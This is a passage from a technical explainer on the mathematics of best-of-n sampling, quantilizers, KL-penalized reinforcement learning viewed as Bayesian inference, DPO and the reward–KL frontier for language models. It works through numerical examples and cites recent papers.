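The KL can also level off and then rise again as n grows. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five outcomes has probability 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. With 100 draws, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best outcome, and the exact KL is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The KL climbs towards 9.2 nats only when n is large enough for the rare outcome to turn up, at around 10,000 draws.

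Gui and colleagues argue that the formula is almost exact because language models have so many possible responses, each with a very low probability. This is reasonable for long, open-ended answers but less so for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on four prompts that they describe as cherry-picked. For prompts with little variety in their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at n of about 20. The reward in that test was the base model's own log-probability, which tends to enlarge the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence because the best completion is then also the most likely one. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead.

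Tied rewards can produce a large gap between the formula and the exact KL even if no text repeats. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of a model's answers to a mathematics problem, and every answer is worded differently. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the filtered distribution, whose KL is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The KL of best-of-64 is almost exactly 1.61 nats, but the formula gives 3.17. The gap bound above does not apply because it assumes distinct rewards. For best-of-n with a verifier, the formula is a poor estimate whenever n is much larger than 1/Z.

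### Estimating the KL from the returned completion

Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses the base probability of the returned completion. They treat the best completion as a single segment of length ε at the right-hand end of the line, and everything to its left as continuous. Let s = (1 − ε)ⁿ be the probability that all n points miss that segment. The KL would then be

d(ε) = s [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s)/ε )

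If ε is the true base probability of the best completion, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL and tighter than the formula. But a developer usually doesn't know which completion is best, so the estimator uses the base probability of the completion that best-of-n returned, averaged over several runs.

In the four-answer example, the average estimate for best-of-4 is 0.614, compared with an exact value of 0.566 and 0.636 from the formula. For best-of-64, the average estimate is 2.81, compared with an exact value of 2.79 and 3.17 from the formula. The estimate improves on the formula more at n = 64 because best-of-64 returns D, the best answer, 96% of the time.

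Beirami and colleagues prove that each estimate lies between zero and the formula. They conjecture that the average estimate is never below the true KL, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests were consistent with this. Until someone proves the conjecture, a developer who needs a guaranteed upper bound on the KL has to use the formula or a reliable value for the best completion's probability. Individual estimates can also vary widely when a rare, high-reward completion appears in only some runs.

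### Choosing block by block

A program can also apply best-of-n within one text. It draws n continuations, or blocks, of a fixed length, appends the best one to the text, and repeats. The reward must score unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL is at most the average number of blocks times (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The n-fold cap on how much a completion's probability can increase also multiplies across blocks. With ten blocks and n = 4, the bound on KL rises from 0.64 to 6.4 nats, and the cap rises from 4 to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Block-by-block selection generates about as many tokens as best-of-4 on whole texts, so it is much more powerful for the same computation, but it loses most of the protection against rare outputs.

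### Win rate

The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that its output has a higher reward than a fresh sample from the base model, with a tie counted as half a win. The comparison uses n + 1 base-model samples, with n for best-of-n and one as the fresh sample. Without ties, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). Repeated answers cause ties, which lower the win rate from 0.8 to 0.776 for best-of-4 on the example. Beirami and colleagues also show that, for distinct rewards, the shortfall is at most (n − 1)/2 × Σ p(y)² and approaches half the best completion's base probability as n grows. In the two-answer example, the win rate cannot exceed 0.75 because half of the base model's samples already match the best answer.

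When the base model rarely repeats an output, best-of-16 beats a single base-model sample about 94% of the time with a KL of at most 1.84 nats, and best-of-100 does so 99% of the time with at most 3.62. Gui and colleagues calculate that, in the continuous case, no distribution with the same KL has a win rate even one percentage point higher than best-of-n's. The win rate measures only how often an output is better, not by how much.

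### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of the base distribution, ranked by reward, and keeps the base proportions within that fraction. If the fraction is 1/n, this is a pass/fail filter with acceptance rate 1/n, so every completion that passes becomes exactly n times as likely and the KL from the base is ln n. OpenAI's post describes best-of-n as roughly the same operation, which explains why its KL is close to ln n.

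The C-or-D filter is a quantilizer for the top fifth of the four-answer distribution, so it can be compared with best-of-5:

| | Best-of-5 | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A or B | 0.33 | 0 |
| Probability of C | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Probability of D | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Mean reward | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| KL from the base, nats | 0.74 | 1.61 |

Neither method makes any completion more than five times as likely as it is under the base model, so the average of any non-negative cost, known or unknown, is at most five times its average under the base model. The quantilizer raises the probability of the best completions to this cap before it gives any probability to worse ones, so no other distribution with the same cap has a higher mean reward.

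Best-of-n does better than a quantilizer when the limit is on KL. In the continuous case, best-of-4 has a KL of 0.64 nats and wins 80% of the time against the base model. A quantilizer with the same KL samples from the top 53% of the base model's outputs and wins only 74% of the time. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n does better at a given KL than sampling until the reward meets a threshold, which is one way to implement a quantilizer. They add that threshold sampling raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

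A quantilizer is the better choice for limiting rare, very harmful outputs, because the cap is the more useful guarantee there and a quantilizer gets more reward under the same cap. If the developer instead wants to limit general drift from the base model, and KL measures that drift adequately, best-of-n is better because it gets a higher win rate for the same KL.

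## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. A program repeatedly samples completions from the model, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely. The distribution that training moves the model toward depends on whether the objective penalizes divergence from the base model.

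### What reward alone selects

Let m be the model in training. Without a penalty, the objective is the mean reward of its samples, Σ m(y) r(y). This mean reaches its maximum, the highest reward of any completion, only if m gives zero probability to every completion that scores less. In the four-answer example, the optimal model always answers D. The objective doesn't depend on the base probabilities, so the optimal model would be the same even if the base model wrote D once in a billion samples.

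Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and cite reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They distinguish it from poor exploration and from faulty rewards. Better exploration would only find D sooner, and even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would be maximized by a single completion or a few tied ones.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on the task. Someone who wants the shortest route through a maze doesn't need a range of longer ones. Korbak and colleagues concede that people may care only about the best output in translation or summarization, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, which matters when mistakes have serious consequences.

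When several completions share the top reward, many distributions maximize the mean reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) stresses how many ties a verifier creates. If the verifier accepts C and D, then always answering C, always answering D and every mixture of the two have a mean reward of 1. The filtered distribution is one of these mixtures, and the objective doesn't favour it over the others.

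### From the penalized objective to the tilt

The penalized objective is

J(m) = Σ m(y) r(y) − β KL(m, p)

The usual reason for the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety. In practice, the penalty on each token is β times the log ratio of its probabilities under m and p, while the reward usually comes at the end of the text. According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), the algorithm PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while the newer GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term.

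The distribution that maximizes J is the exponential tilt from the discussion of graded acceptance:

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β, where Z_β = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

To prove this, write out the KL divergence and collect everything under one sum:

J(m) = Σ m(y) [ r(y) − β ln( m(y)/p(y) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β:

J(m) = −β Σ m(y) [ ln( m(y)/p(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

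J(m) = −β Σ m(y) ln( m(y) / [p(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

By the definition of the tilt, the product in square brackets equals Z_β t(y). Substituting this and separating out ln Z_β gives

J(m) = β ln Z_β − β KL(m, t)

The term β ln Z_β doesn't depend on m, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(m, t), the reverse KL from the model to the tilt. This KL is zero only when m = t.

With β = 1, the example has Z_β = 3.428 and ln Z_β = 1.232. The tilt's mean reward is 1.763 and its KL from the base is 0.531, so J = 1.763 − 0.531 = 1.232, as the formula requires. Other distributions fall short by exactly their distance from the tilt:

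| Distribution | Mean reward | KL from the base | J | KL to the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Always D | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| C-or-D filter | 2.25 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Tilt | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 0 |

A neural network can't represent every distribution, but Dymetman points out that the equivalence holds within any restricted set of models. In such a set, the model with the highest J also has the smallest reverse KL to the tilt.

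### Large and small β

A large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a small one concentrates the tilt on the best completions:

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

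With a verifier, all passing completions get the same weight, so they keep their base proportions at every β. Only the total probability of passing changes. If the base model passes with probability Z and the tilt with probability μ, then

μ / (1 − μ) = exp(1/β) × Z / (1 − Z)

For the C-or-D verifier, where Z = 0.2, the tilt passes 40% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.25. Dymetman uses this relation to argue that developers should choose a target pass rate and work out β from it, because the same β gives different pass rates for different base models. Reaching a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 for a base model that passes 10% of the time and β = 0.46 for one that passes half the time.

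As β approaches 0, the tilt t converges to the filtered distribution q in forward KL, because KL(q, t) is ln(1/μ), which shrinks to zero. The reverse KL(t, q) is infinite for every positive β, because t gives some probability to failing completions, which q rules out. A softmax model m also gives them some probability, so nobody can train it by minimizing KL(m, q) directly.

Using a small β to approach this limit can also make the model collapse onto a few of the texts that pass. Dymetman computed a toy case exactly, with three-token texts over a three-token vocabulary and a verifier that checks whether the first and last tokens match. The trained model conditioned only on the previous token, so it couldn't represent the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single text, although nine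 texts pass. A model of the same kind could have come much closer to the filtered distribution, but with a lower pass rate, and at small β even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs the KL penalty. Gradient ascent also collapsed at small β when the model could represent the target exactly, so limited capacity isn't the only cause.

### Base model as prior, reward as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability before the evidence (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The evidence is a yes-or-no event, O, which they call optimality.

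Rewards are assumed never to be positive, because the likelihoods are probabilities and can't exceed 1. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this, and the likelihoods then equal the acceptance probabilities from graded acceptance. The probability of O under the base model is the acceptance rate, which is 0.171 for the example at β = 1. The objective J is therefore at most ln 0.171, or −1.77, and reaches this value when m = t. Statisticians call such an objective an evidence lower bound, and adjusting a model to raise it is variational inference.

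This interpretation works for any reward with a maximum, even one assigned at random, so it doesn't show that the reward is evidence of anything. It is most literal when the reward is a log-probability. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so at β = 1 the tilt is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies another such reward, the log-probability of a reference answer after a model's reasoning. If that probability comes from the base model, the tilt at β = 1 is the base model's distribution over reasoning, given that the reference answer follows.

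Reward models trained on human comparisons are different. They usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reader prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁)) / [ exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ]

If C scores one point more than B, a reader prefers C 73% of the time. Differences in reward are therefore log odds, and exp(r) isn't the probability of any event a person could observe. Conditioning on an observable event gives different weights. Suppose the evidence is that a reader prefers the completion to a fixed copy of C, with a coin toss if the completion is C itself. The likelihoods for A to D are then 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the posterior probability of D is 0.15, about half its probability under the exponential tilt. The exponential is a modelling choice, which Korbak and colleagues describe as the standard way, but not the only way, to turn a reward into a distribution.

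The choice of β is also hard to justify as inference. Setting β to 0.1 instead of 1 raises every likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent tests had all given the same result, when the developer has collected only one set of judgements. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that mean reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base throughout training. The Bayesian account doesn't explain this pattern either, because the posterior describes only where training should end and not the path it takes.

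### The tilt one token at a time

A model needs probabilities for the next token, and the tilt defines them. Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over base-model completions that begin with the partial text s. Adding up t(y) over all those completions gives the tilt's probability of passing through s:

t(s) = p(s) W(s) / Z_β

Dividing this formula for s plus one more token, x, by the formula for s alone gives

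t(x | s) = p(x | s) × W(s, x) / W(s)

This is the earlier rule for adjusting token probabilities, with the expected exponentiated reward of the branches below each token as the average weight.

Rewards must be exponentiated before they are averaged. Suppose that in the four-answer example the opening token "Yes" leads only to A or D, and "No" only to B or C. "Yes" has base probability 0.55 and mean reward 0.27, while "No" has base probability 0.45 and mean reward 1.33. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives "No" probability 0.56. At β = 0.5, it gives "Yes" probability 0.67, because the rare D now has more weight than B and C combined. A method that used only mean reward would favour "No" at every β.

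Zhao and colleagues show that W for a partial text is the average of W over its possible one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's token probabilities. In principle, one could compute W by working backwards from the finished texts to the start, but there are too many of them. In reinforcement learning, this recursion is called the soft Bellman equation, and β ln W is the soft value of a partial text.

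### Approximating the lookahead by sampling

Sequential Monte Carlo replaces the exact calculation with a population of partial texts. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which applies the method to language models without any training, describes three repeated steps:

- Extend: add a token or a longer block to each partial text.
- Weight: multiply each text's weight by the change in its estimated prospects. If the base model proposes the tokens, this factor is the new estimate of W divided by the old one.
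- Resample: copy texts with large weights and drop those with small ones, then make the weights equal again.

Programs often resample only when the weights are uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights. Four texts with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. If the program never resamples and the proposal is the base model, the method is soft best-of-n, which compares only finished texts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that weighting complete strings suits language models poorly because they generate text step by step. It also notes that the method's estimate of the target distribution is biased when the population is finite.

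Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate W from partial texts. The final weights use the true reward, so a poor estimate wastes samples but doesn't change the distribution the method approaches as the population grows. They also use sequential Monte Carlo to bound ln Z_β from above and below, though the upper bound needs at least one exact sample from the tilt. With both bounds, a developer can estimate the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the tilt in either direction.

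Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, extend the approach to agents, which are language models that take a series of actions in an environment such as a web shop. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that hides their parameters, so outsiders can't fine-tune them by reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues run 15 copies of the agent in parallel and train a smaller network to predict future reward from the history so far. At chosen steps, they drop unpromising runs and copy promising ones. They report the score of the best run at the end:

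| Environment | Agent's model | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop (shopping) | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld (experiments) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld (experiments) | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

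In the last case, best-of-15 was better. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's runs were short and already good, which left the value network little variety to learn from, so it discarded some promising runs. They didn't use the OpenAI models' built-in reasoning. On SciWorld, their method also beat a published score for a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with GRPO, but it needed 25 runs of the same base model.

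These results show that the search finds good runs, but not that it samples from the tilt. The method returns the best run rather than a random draw from the posterior. The network also learns mean future reward instead of the soft value, and this substitution leads to the wrong opening token in the "Yes" and "No" example. Hwang and colleagues report that this simpler training compares well with the correct version, which takes more compute.

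Random environments also cause a difficulty. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the base distribution, so the tilt makes lucky responses more likely along with good actions. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the base model chooses each half the time. At β = 0.5, the agent gambles in 85% of runs under the tilted distribution over whole runs, and the gamble nearly always succeeds. But an agent that controls only its own choice maximizes the penalized objective by gambling 20% of the time. The problem doesn't arise for plain text generation, where the model's own tokens determine the whole outcome.

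### Separating the target from the method

Korbak and colleagues' main practical recommendation is to treat alignment as two problems, modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution, such as a filtered or tilted version of the base model, and inference means producing samples close to that target. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference, while rejection sampling and other methods that act at generation time are sampling-based inference. A model can misbehave because its designers chose the wrong target or because training failed to approximate the right one, and these failures need different fixes. The separation is useful even if one rejects the Bayesian interpretation of the reward.

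They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. The penalized objective can be written as ordinary reward maximization only if the reward is redefined as r(y) + β ln( p(y)/m(y) ), which depends on the model being trained, and nothing in reinforcement learning itself motivates this choice. They also argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without KL minimization, while KL minimization works well without reinforcement learning, as in generative distributional control, which minimizes the forward KL to an explicit target and has no equivalent as reward maximization. They conclude that KL minimization accounts for the success of the penalized method.

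The Bayesian account explains well why the penalty preserves variety, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. The two descriptions have the same optimum and the same gradients on the penalized objective, so no training result could favour one over the other. A developer who wants varied outputs could also reward variety directly instead of relying on the base model for it. The claim that training degenerates without the penalty has become harder to defend now that some recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty.

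The mathematics is older than language models. Hwang and colleagues trace control as inference, which treats good decisions as a posterior, to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997, and Levine wrote a widely cited tutorial on it in 2018. Dymetman traces the penalized objective to control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Jaques and colleagues applied this objective to sequence generators in 2017, under the name KL-control, and to dialogue in 2019. Also in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined it with reward models trained on human comparisons, and this combination became the standard approach.

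### Reading a reward off a fine-tuned model

Rafailov and colleagues turn the tilt formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln( t(y)/p(y) ) + β ln Z_β

The last term is the same for every completion of a prompt. In the example with β = 1, the log ratios of the tilt to the base are −1.232, −0.232, 0.768 and 1.768. Adding ln Z_β = 1.232 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3.

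Nobody can compute Z_β for a real model, but it cancels in comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown constant drops out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore defines the reward of the model in training as β ln( m(y)/p(y) ) and fits it to human comparisons. For a pair in which a person preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−ln σ( β ln( m(y_w)/p(y_w) ) − β ln( m(y_l)/p(y_l) ) )

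where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Before training, m = p, so the model predicts every preference with probability 0.5. At the tilt with β = 1, it predicts that a reader prefers C to B 73% of the time, as the rewards imply. Training needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

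The same inversion applies to any model and any base with full support, however the model was trained. A model fine-tuned on cookery books is the exact optimum for the reward β ln(m/p). We therefore learn very little about a model from knowing that it is optimal for some reward, just as we learn little from knowing that a distribution is a reweighting of the base, since almost any distribution is. The ratio m/p doesn't determine β, and doubling β doubles all the implied rewards. The ratio also leaves a free constant in the reward for each prompt, so we can't use it to tell whether a model's answer to one question is better than its answer to another.

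Comparisons constrain only the completions that people compared. If a model halves the probabilities of both completions in a pair, the loss for that pair doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to completions that nobody has judged. The derivation guarantees the tilt only if the data determine all the reward differences and training finds the optimum.

### Training without the penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Dymetman cites Liu and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2025), who recommend this because the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Yu and colleagues' recipe, DAPO, has become a common baseline. Practice still varies, and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* omits the penalty from its main runs on tasks without a verifier but keeps it for tasks with one.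 *Sparsity Curse* (2026) writes the objective for verifier rewards without a penalty, then describes adding one as common. According to Dymetman, DeepSeek-R1, an influential early reasoning model, used GRPO with the penalty.

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue and on programming problems. With a KL penalty, both the reward and the distance from the base levelled off early. Without any constraint, the reward rose and then dropped suddenly while the KL rose sharply. Their own method, in which the base model lightly corrects the trained model's outputs and the trained model learns from the corrections, kept improving. Ma and colleagues treat the plateau as a defect of the penalty. It also follows from the derivation, because at a fixed β the optimum is a tilt at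 a finite distance from the base, and a smaller β would allow a higher plateau. Removing the penalty can therefore be harmful in a small model trained with PPO, but recipes such as DAPO keep training stable in other ways.

At β = 0, there is no longer a posterior to target. Every distribution that always passes the verifier is equally good, and the starting point and the algorithm determine which one training approaches. Some algorithms would still produce a tilt of the base model. If each update exactly maximizes reward minus β₀ times the KL from the current model, instead of from the base, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β₀). After k updates, the model is the base model's tilt with β = β₀/k. Ten updates with β₀ = 10 give the same result as one with β = 1, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty from the base. Ma and colleagues note that PPO, GRPO and DAPO all limit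 how far each update can move from the current model, so this is a reasonable first approximation of them.

Unlike the verifier tilts, plain gradient ascent changes the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers, even in the four-answer example. Suppose the parameters are the four softmax scores, training starts from the base model, and C and D receive equal reward. Each step raises the score of C more than that of D, because the gradient for an answer is proportional to its current probability. By the time the model passes 92% of the time, C is about 28 times as likely as D, compared with three times under the base model and every verifier tilt. If training continues forever, the probability of D goes to zero.

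## When best-of-n and the exponential tilt agree

Filtering, best-of-n and the exponential tilt all preserve the relative probabilities of answers with the same reward, whereas plain gradient ascent can change them. The three methods differ only in how much probability they give to each reward level, which makes them easy to compare.

### The equal-reward property

Suppose completions y and y′ have the same reward, and a method's weights depend only on reward. Both completions then get the same weight w, which cancels along with Z:

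q(y) / q(y′) = p(y)w / ( p(y′)w ) = p(y) / p(y′)

This covers filtering and the tilt. Best-of-n chooses among the n texts using only their rewards and breaks ties at random. Given its reward, each text is a random draw from the base model's completions with that reward. Because the choice depends on nothing else about the texts, the returned text is also such a draw. The same argument applies to soft best-of-n.

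If answer B in the four-answer example came in two wordings, with base probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, the first would stay twice as likely as the second under every method. The tilt at β = 1 would give them 0.159 and 0.079, and best-of-4 would give them 0.231 and 0.116. A program that broke ties in favour of shorter texts would lose this property. The property applies only to answers with the same score, so if longer answers tend to score higher, all three methods still make answers longer.

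*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves the property for the tilt and shows that the tilted model's KL from the base model equals the KL between their reward distributions. Changing the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward would increase the KL without increasing the reward.

### Best-of-n as a tilt of a different reward

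In the continuous case, best-of-n multiplies the base probability by n Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the fraction of base-model samples that score no higher. Since Fⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1) ln F), best-of-n is exactly the tilt with β = 1 for the reward

(n − 1) ln F(y)

This transformed reward ranks completions in the same order as the original but spaces them differently. Moving from the median to the top adds 0.69(n − 1) to the transformed reward, while moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th adds only 0.009(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore strongly avoids poor completions but hardly distinguishes between very good ones.

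With a finite number of answers, the transformed reward is the logarithm of the ratio of best-of-n probability to base probability. For best-of-4 in the example, it is −2.08 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.99 for C and 1.31 for D. The original reward rises by one point from each answer to the next, but the transformed reward is 2.2 points higher for B than for A and only 0.3 points higher for D than for C.

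Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as essentially the result of reinforcement learning on a particular increasing transformation of the reward. They use F itself, not its logarithm, because the mean of F is the win rate against the base model. The distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL is therefore a tilt with weights exp(cF), where c sets the KL. Its win rate exceeds that of best-of-n at the same KL by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the tilt wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%.

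A small change to best-of-n brings it closer still. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose n at random for each request, as one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, as F is, averaging n xⁿ⁻¹ over the random n gives the density

(μx + 1) exp(μ(x − 1))

The exponential factor is a tilt, and the factor in front changes much more slowly when μ is large. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that this "best-of-Poisson" has at most 0.007 nats more KL than a tilt with the same mean reward. Best-of-2 has 0.020 nats more. The mean μ can take any positive value, so a developer can adjust the KL smoothly. For other reward distributions, the method approximates a tilt of F rather than of the original reward.

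### When the two are identical

Best-of-n equals a tilt of the original reward only if (n − 1) ln F is a straight-line function of the reward with slope 1/β. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, with continuous rewards, this requires the rewards to have a maximum and the shortfall from it to follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is g, best-of-n equals the tilt with β = g/(n − 1). (They write β for what is 1/β here.) The smallest of n exponential shortfalls is exponential with mean g/n, and the tilt produces the same distribution.

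They also study d equally likely one-token answers with rewards spaced to follow this pattern. The KL between the two methods is then about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

The theorem assumes distinct rewards, so it doesn't cover verifiers that only pass or fail a response. With such a verifier, best-of-n matches the exponential tilt exactly for every n, because there are only two reward levels and some β gives the tilt the same pass rate as best-of-n. If the base model passes 20% of the time, best-of-4 passes 59% of the time and matches the tilt with β ≈ 0.57.

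### The reward–KL frontier

The frontier is the curve of the highest mean reward possible at each KL from the base model. Every point on it is a tilt. To see why, take the earlier result that reward minus β times the KL equals β ln Z_β − β KL(m, t) for any distribution m. Subtracting this equation for m from the same equation for the tilt t gives

reward(t) − reward(m) = β [ KL(t, p) − KL(m, p) ] + β KL(m, t)

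If m is no further from the base than t is, neither term on the right can be negative. The tilt t therefore has a mean reward at least as high as that of m, and the two mean rewards are equal only if m = t.

In the four-answer example, the tilt at β = 1 has a mean reward of 1.763 and a KL of 0.531. Best-of-4 has a lower mean reward, 1.713, and a higher KL, 0.566. The largest mean reward possible at that KL is 1.797, which the tilt reaches at β = 0.97. Best-of-4 achieves 92% of that tilt's gain over the base model's mean reward of 0.75.

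The equation also limits how far a nearly optimal method can be from the tilt. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if m's KL from the base is no larger than the tilt's, and its mean reward is within ε of the tilt's, then KL(m, t) is at most ε/β. For best-of-4, the reward shortfall is 0.084 and β is 0.97, so the bound is 0.087 nats. This is the exact value of KL(m, t), because best-of-4 and the tilt have the same KL from the base. The bound is weak when β is small, because a small loss of reward then allows a large distance.

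### The gain as a sum of two KL divergences

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, give an exact formula for the reward gained at each point on the frontier:

reward(t) − reward(p) = β [ KL(t, p) + KL(p, t) ]

The proof starts from the formula that recovers a reward from the tilt, r = β ln(t/p) + β ln Z_β. The average of r is β KL(t, p) + β ln Z_β over samples from the tilt and −β KL(p, t) + β ln Z_β over samples from the base model. Subtracting the second average from the first gives β times the sum of the two KL divergences. In the example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.531 and 0.482, which add up to 1.013, the rise in mean reward from 0.750 to 1.763.

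The formula still requires samples from the tilt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and the normalized weight exp(r/β)/Z_β. A developer can estimate this covariance from base-model samples by subtracting the plain average of their rewards from the weighted average. Suppose four draws at β = 1 are A, A, B and C. The weighted average is 1.45 and the plain average is 0.75, so the estimated gain is 0.70, well below the true 1.013 because the draws contain no D. The developer can also use the same weights to estimate the KL, and so estimate the whole frontier before training anything.

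### The square-root law

Earlier work found that reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL. This scaling is a special case of the formula derived by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, although they write that their formula "disproves" it.

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², and it is the same in both directions:

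KL(t, p) = KL(p, t) = σ² / (2β²)

The two-KL formula then gives a gain of β × σ²/β² = σ²/β. Eliminating β gives

gain = σ √( 2 KL(t, p) )

For other reward distributions, the law holds approximately near the base model. When β is large, the gain is about the variance of the reward divided by β, and the KL is about the variance divided by 2β², which together give the same square-root law. In the four-answer example, the law predicts a gain of 0.081 at β = 10, and the true gain is 0.082. At β = 1, it predicts 0.91, and the true gain is 1.01.

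At larger KL, the square-root law can fail badly. With a verifier, the gain can't exceed 1 − Z, however large the KL. If the base model's rewards instead have an exponential upper tail with mean 1, a tilt can gain 9 points at a KL of 6.7 nats, while the law predicts a gain of 3.7. Monteiro Paes and colleagues refute the idea that one square-root law holds for every reward distribution. Their result is consistent with the square-root upper bound that Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure proved for rewards with thin enough tails.

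The law may also explain the pattern Bai and colleagues saw during training, if the rewards are roughly normally distributed and repeated small updates take the model through tilts with decreasing β.

Normal rewards also make it possible to calculate how far best-of-n falls below the frontier. The table gives gains in standard deviations of the base model's reward:

| n | KL from the base | Gain of the tilt | Gain of best-of-n | Share of the tilt's gain | KL(best-of-n, tilt) |
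|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 91% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 93% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 3.85 | 95% | 0.81 |

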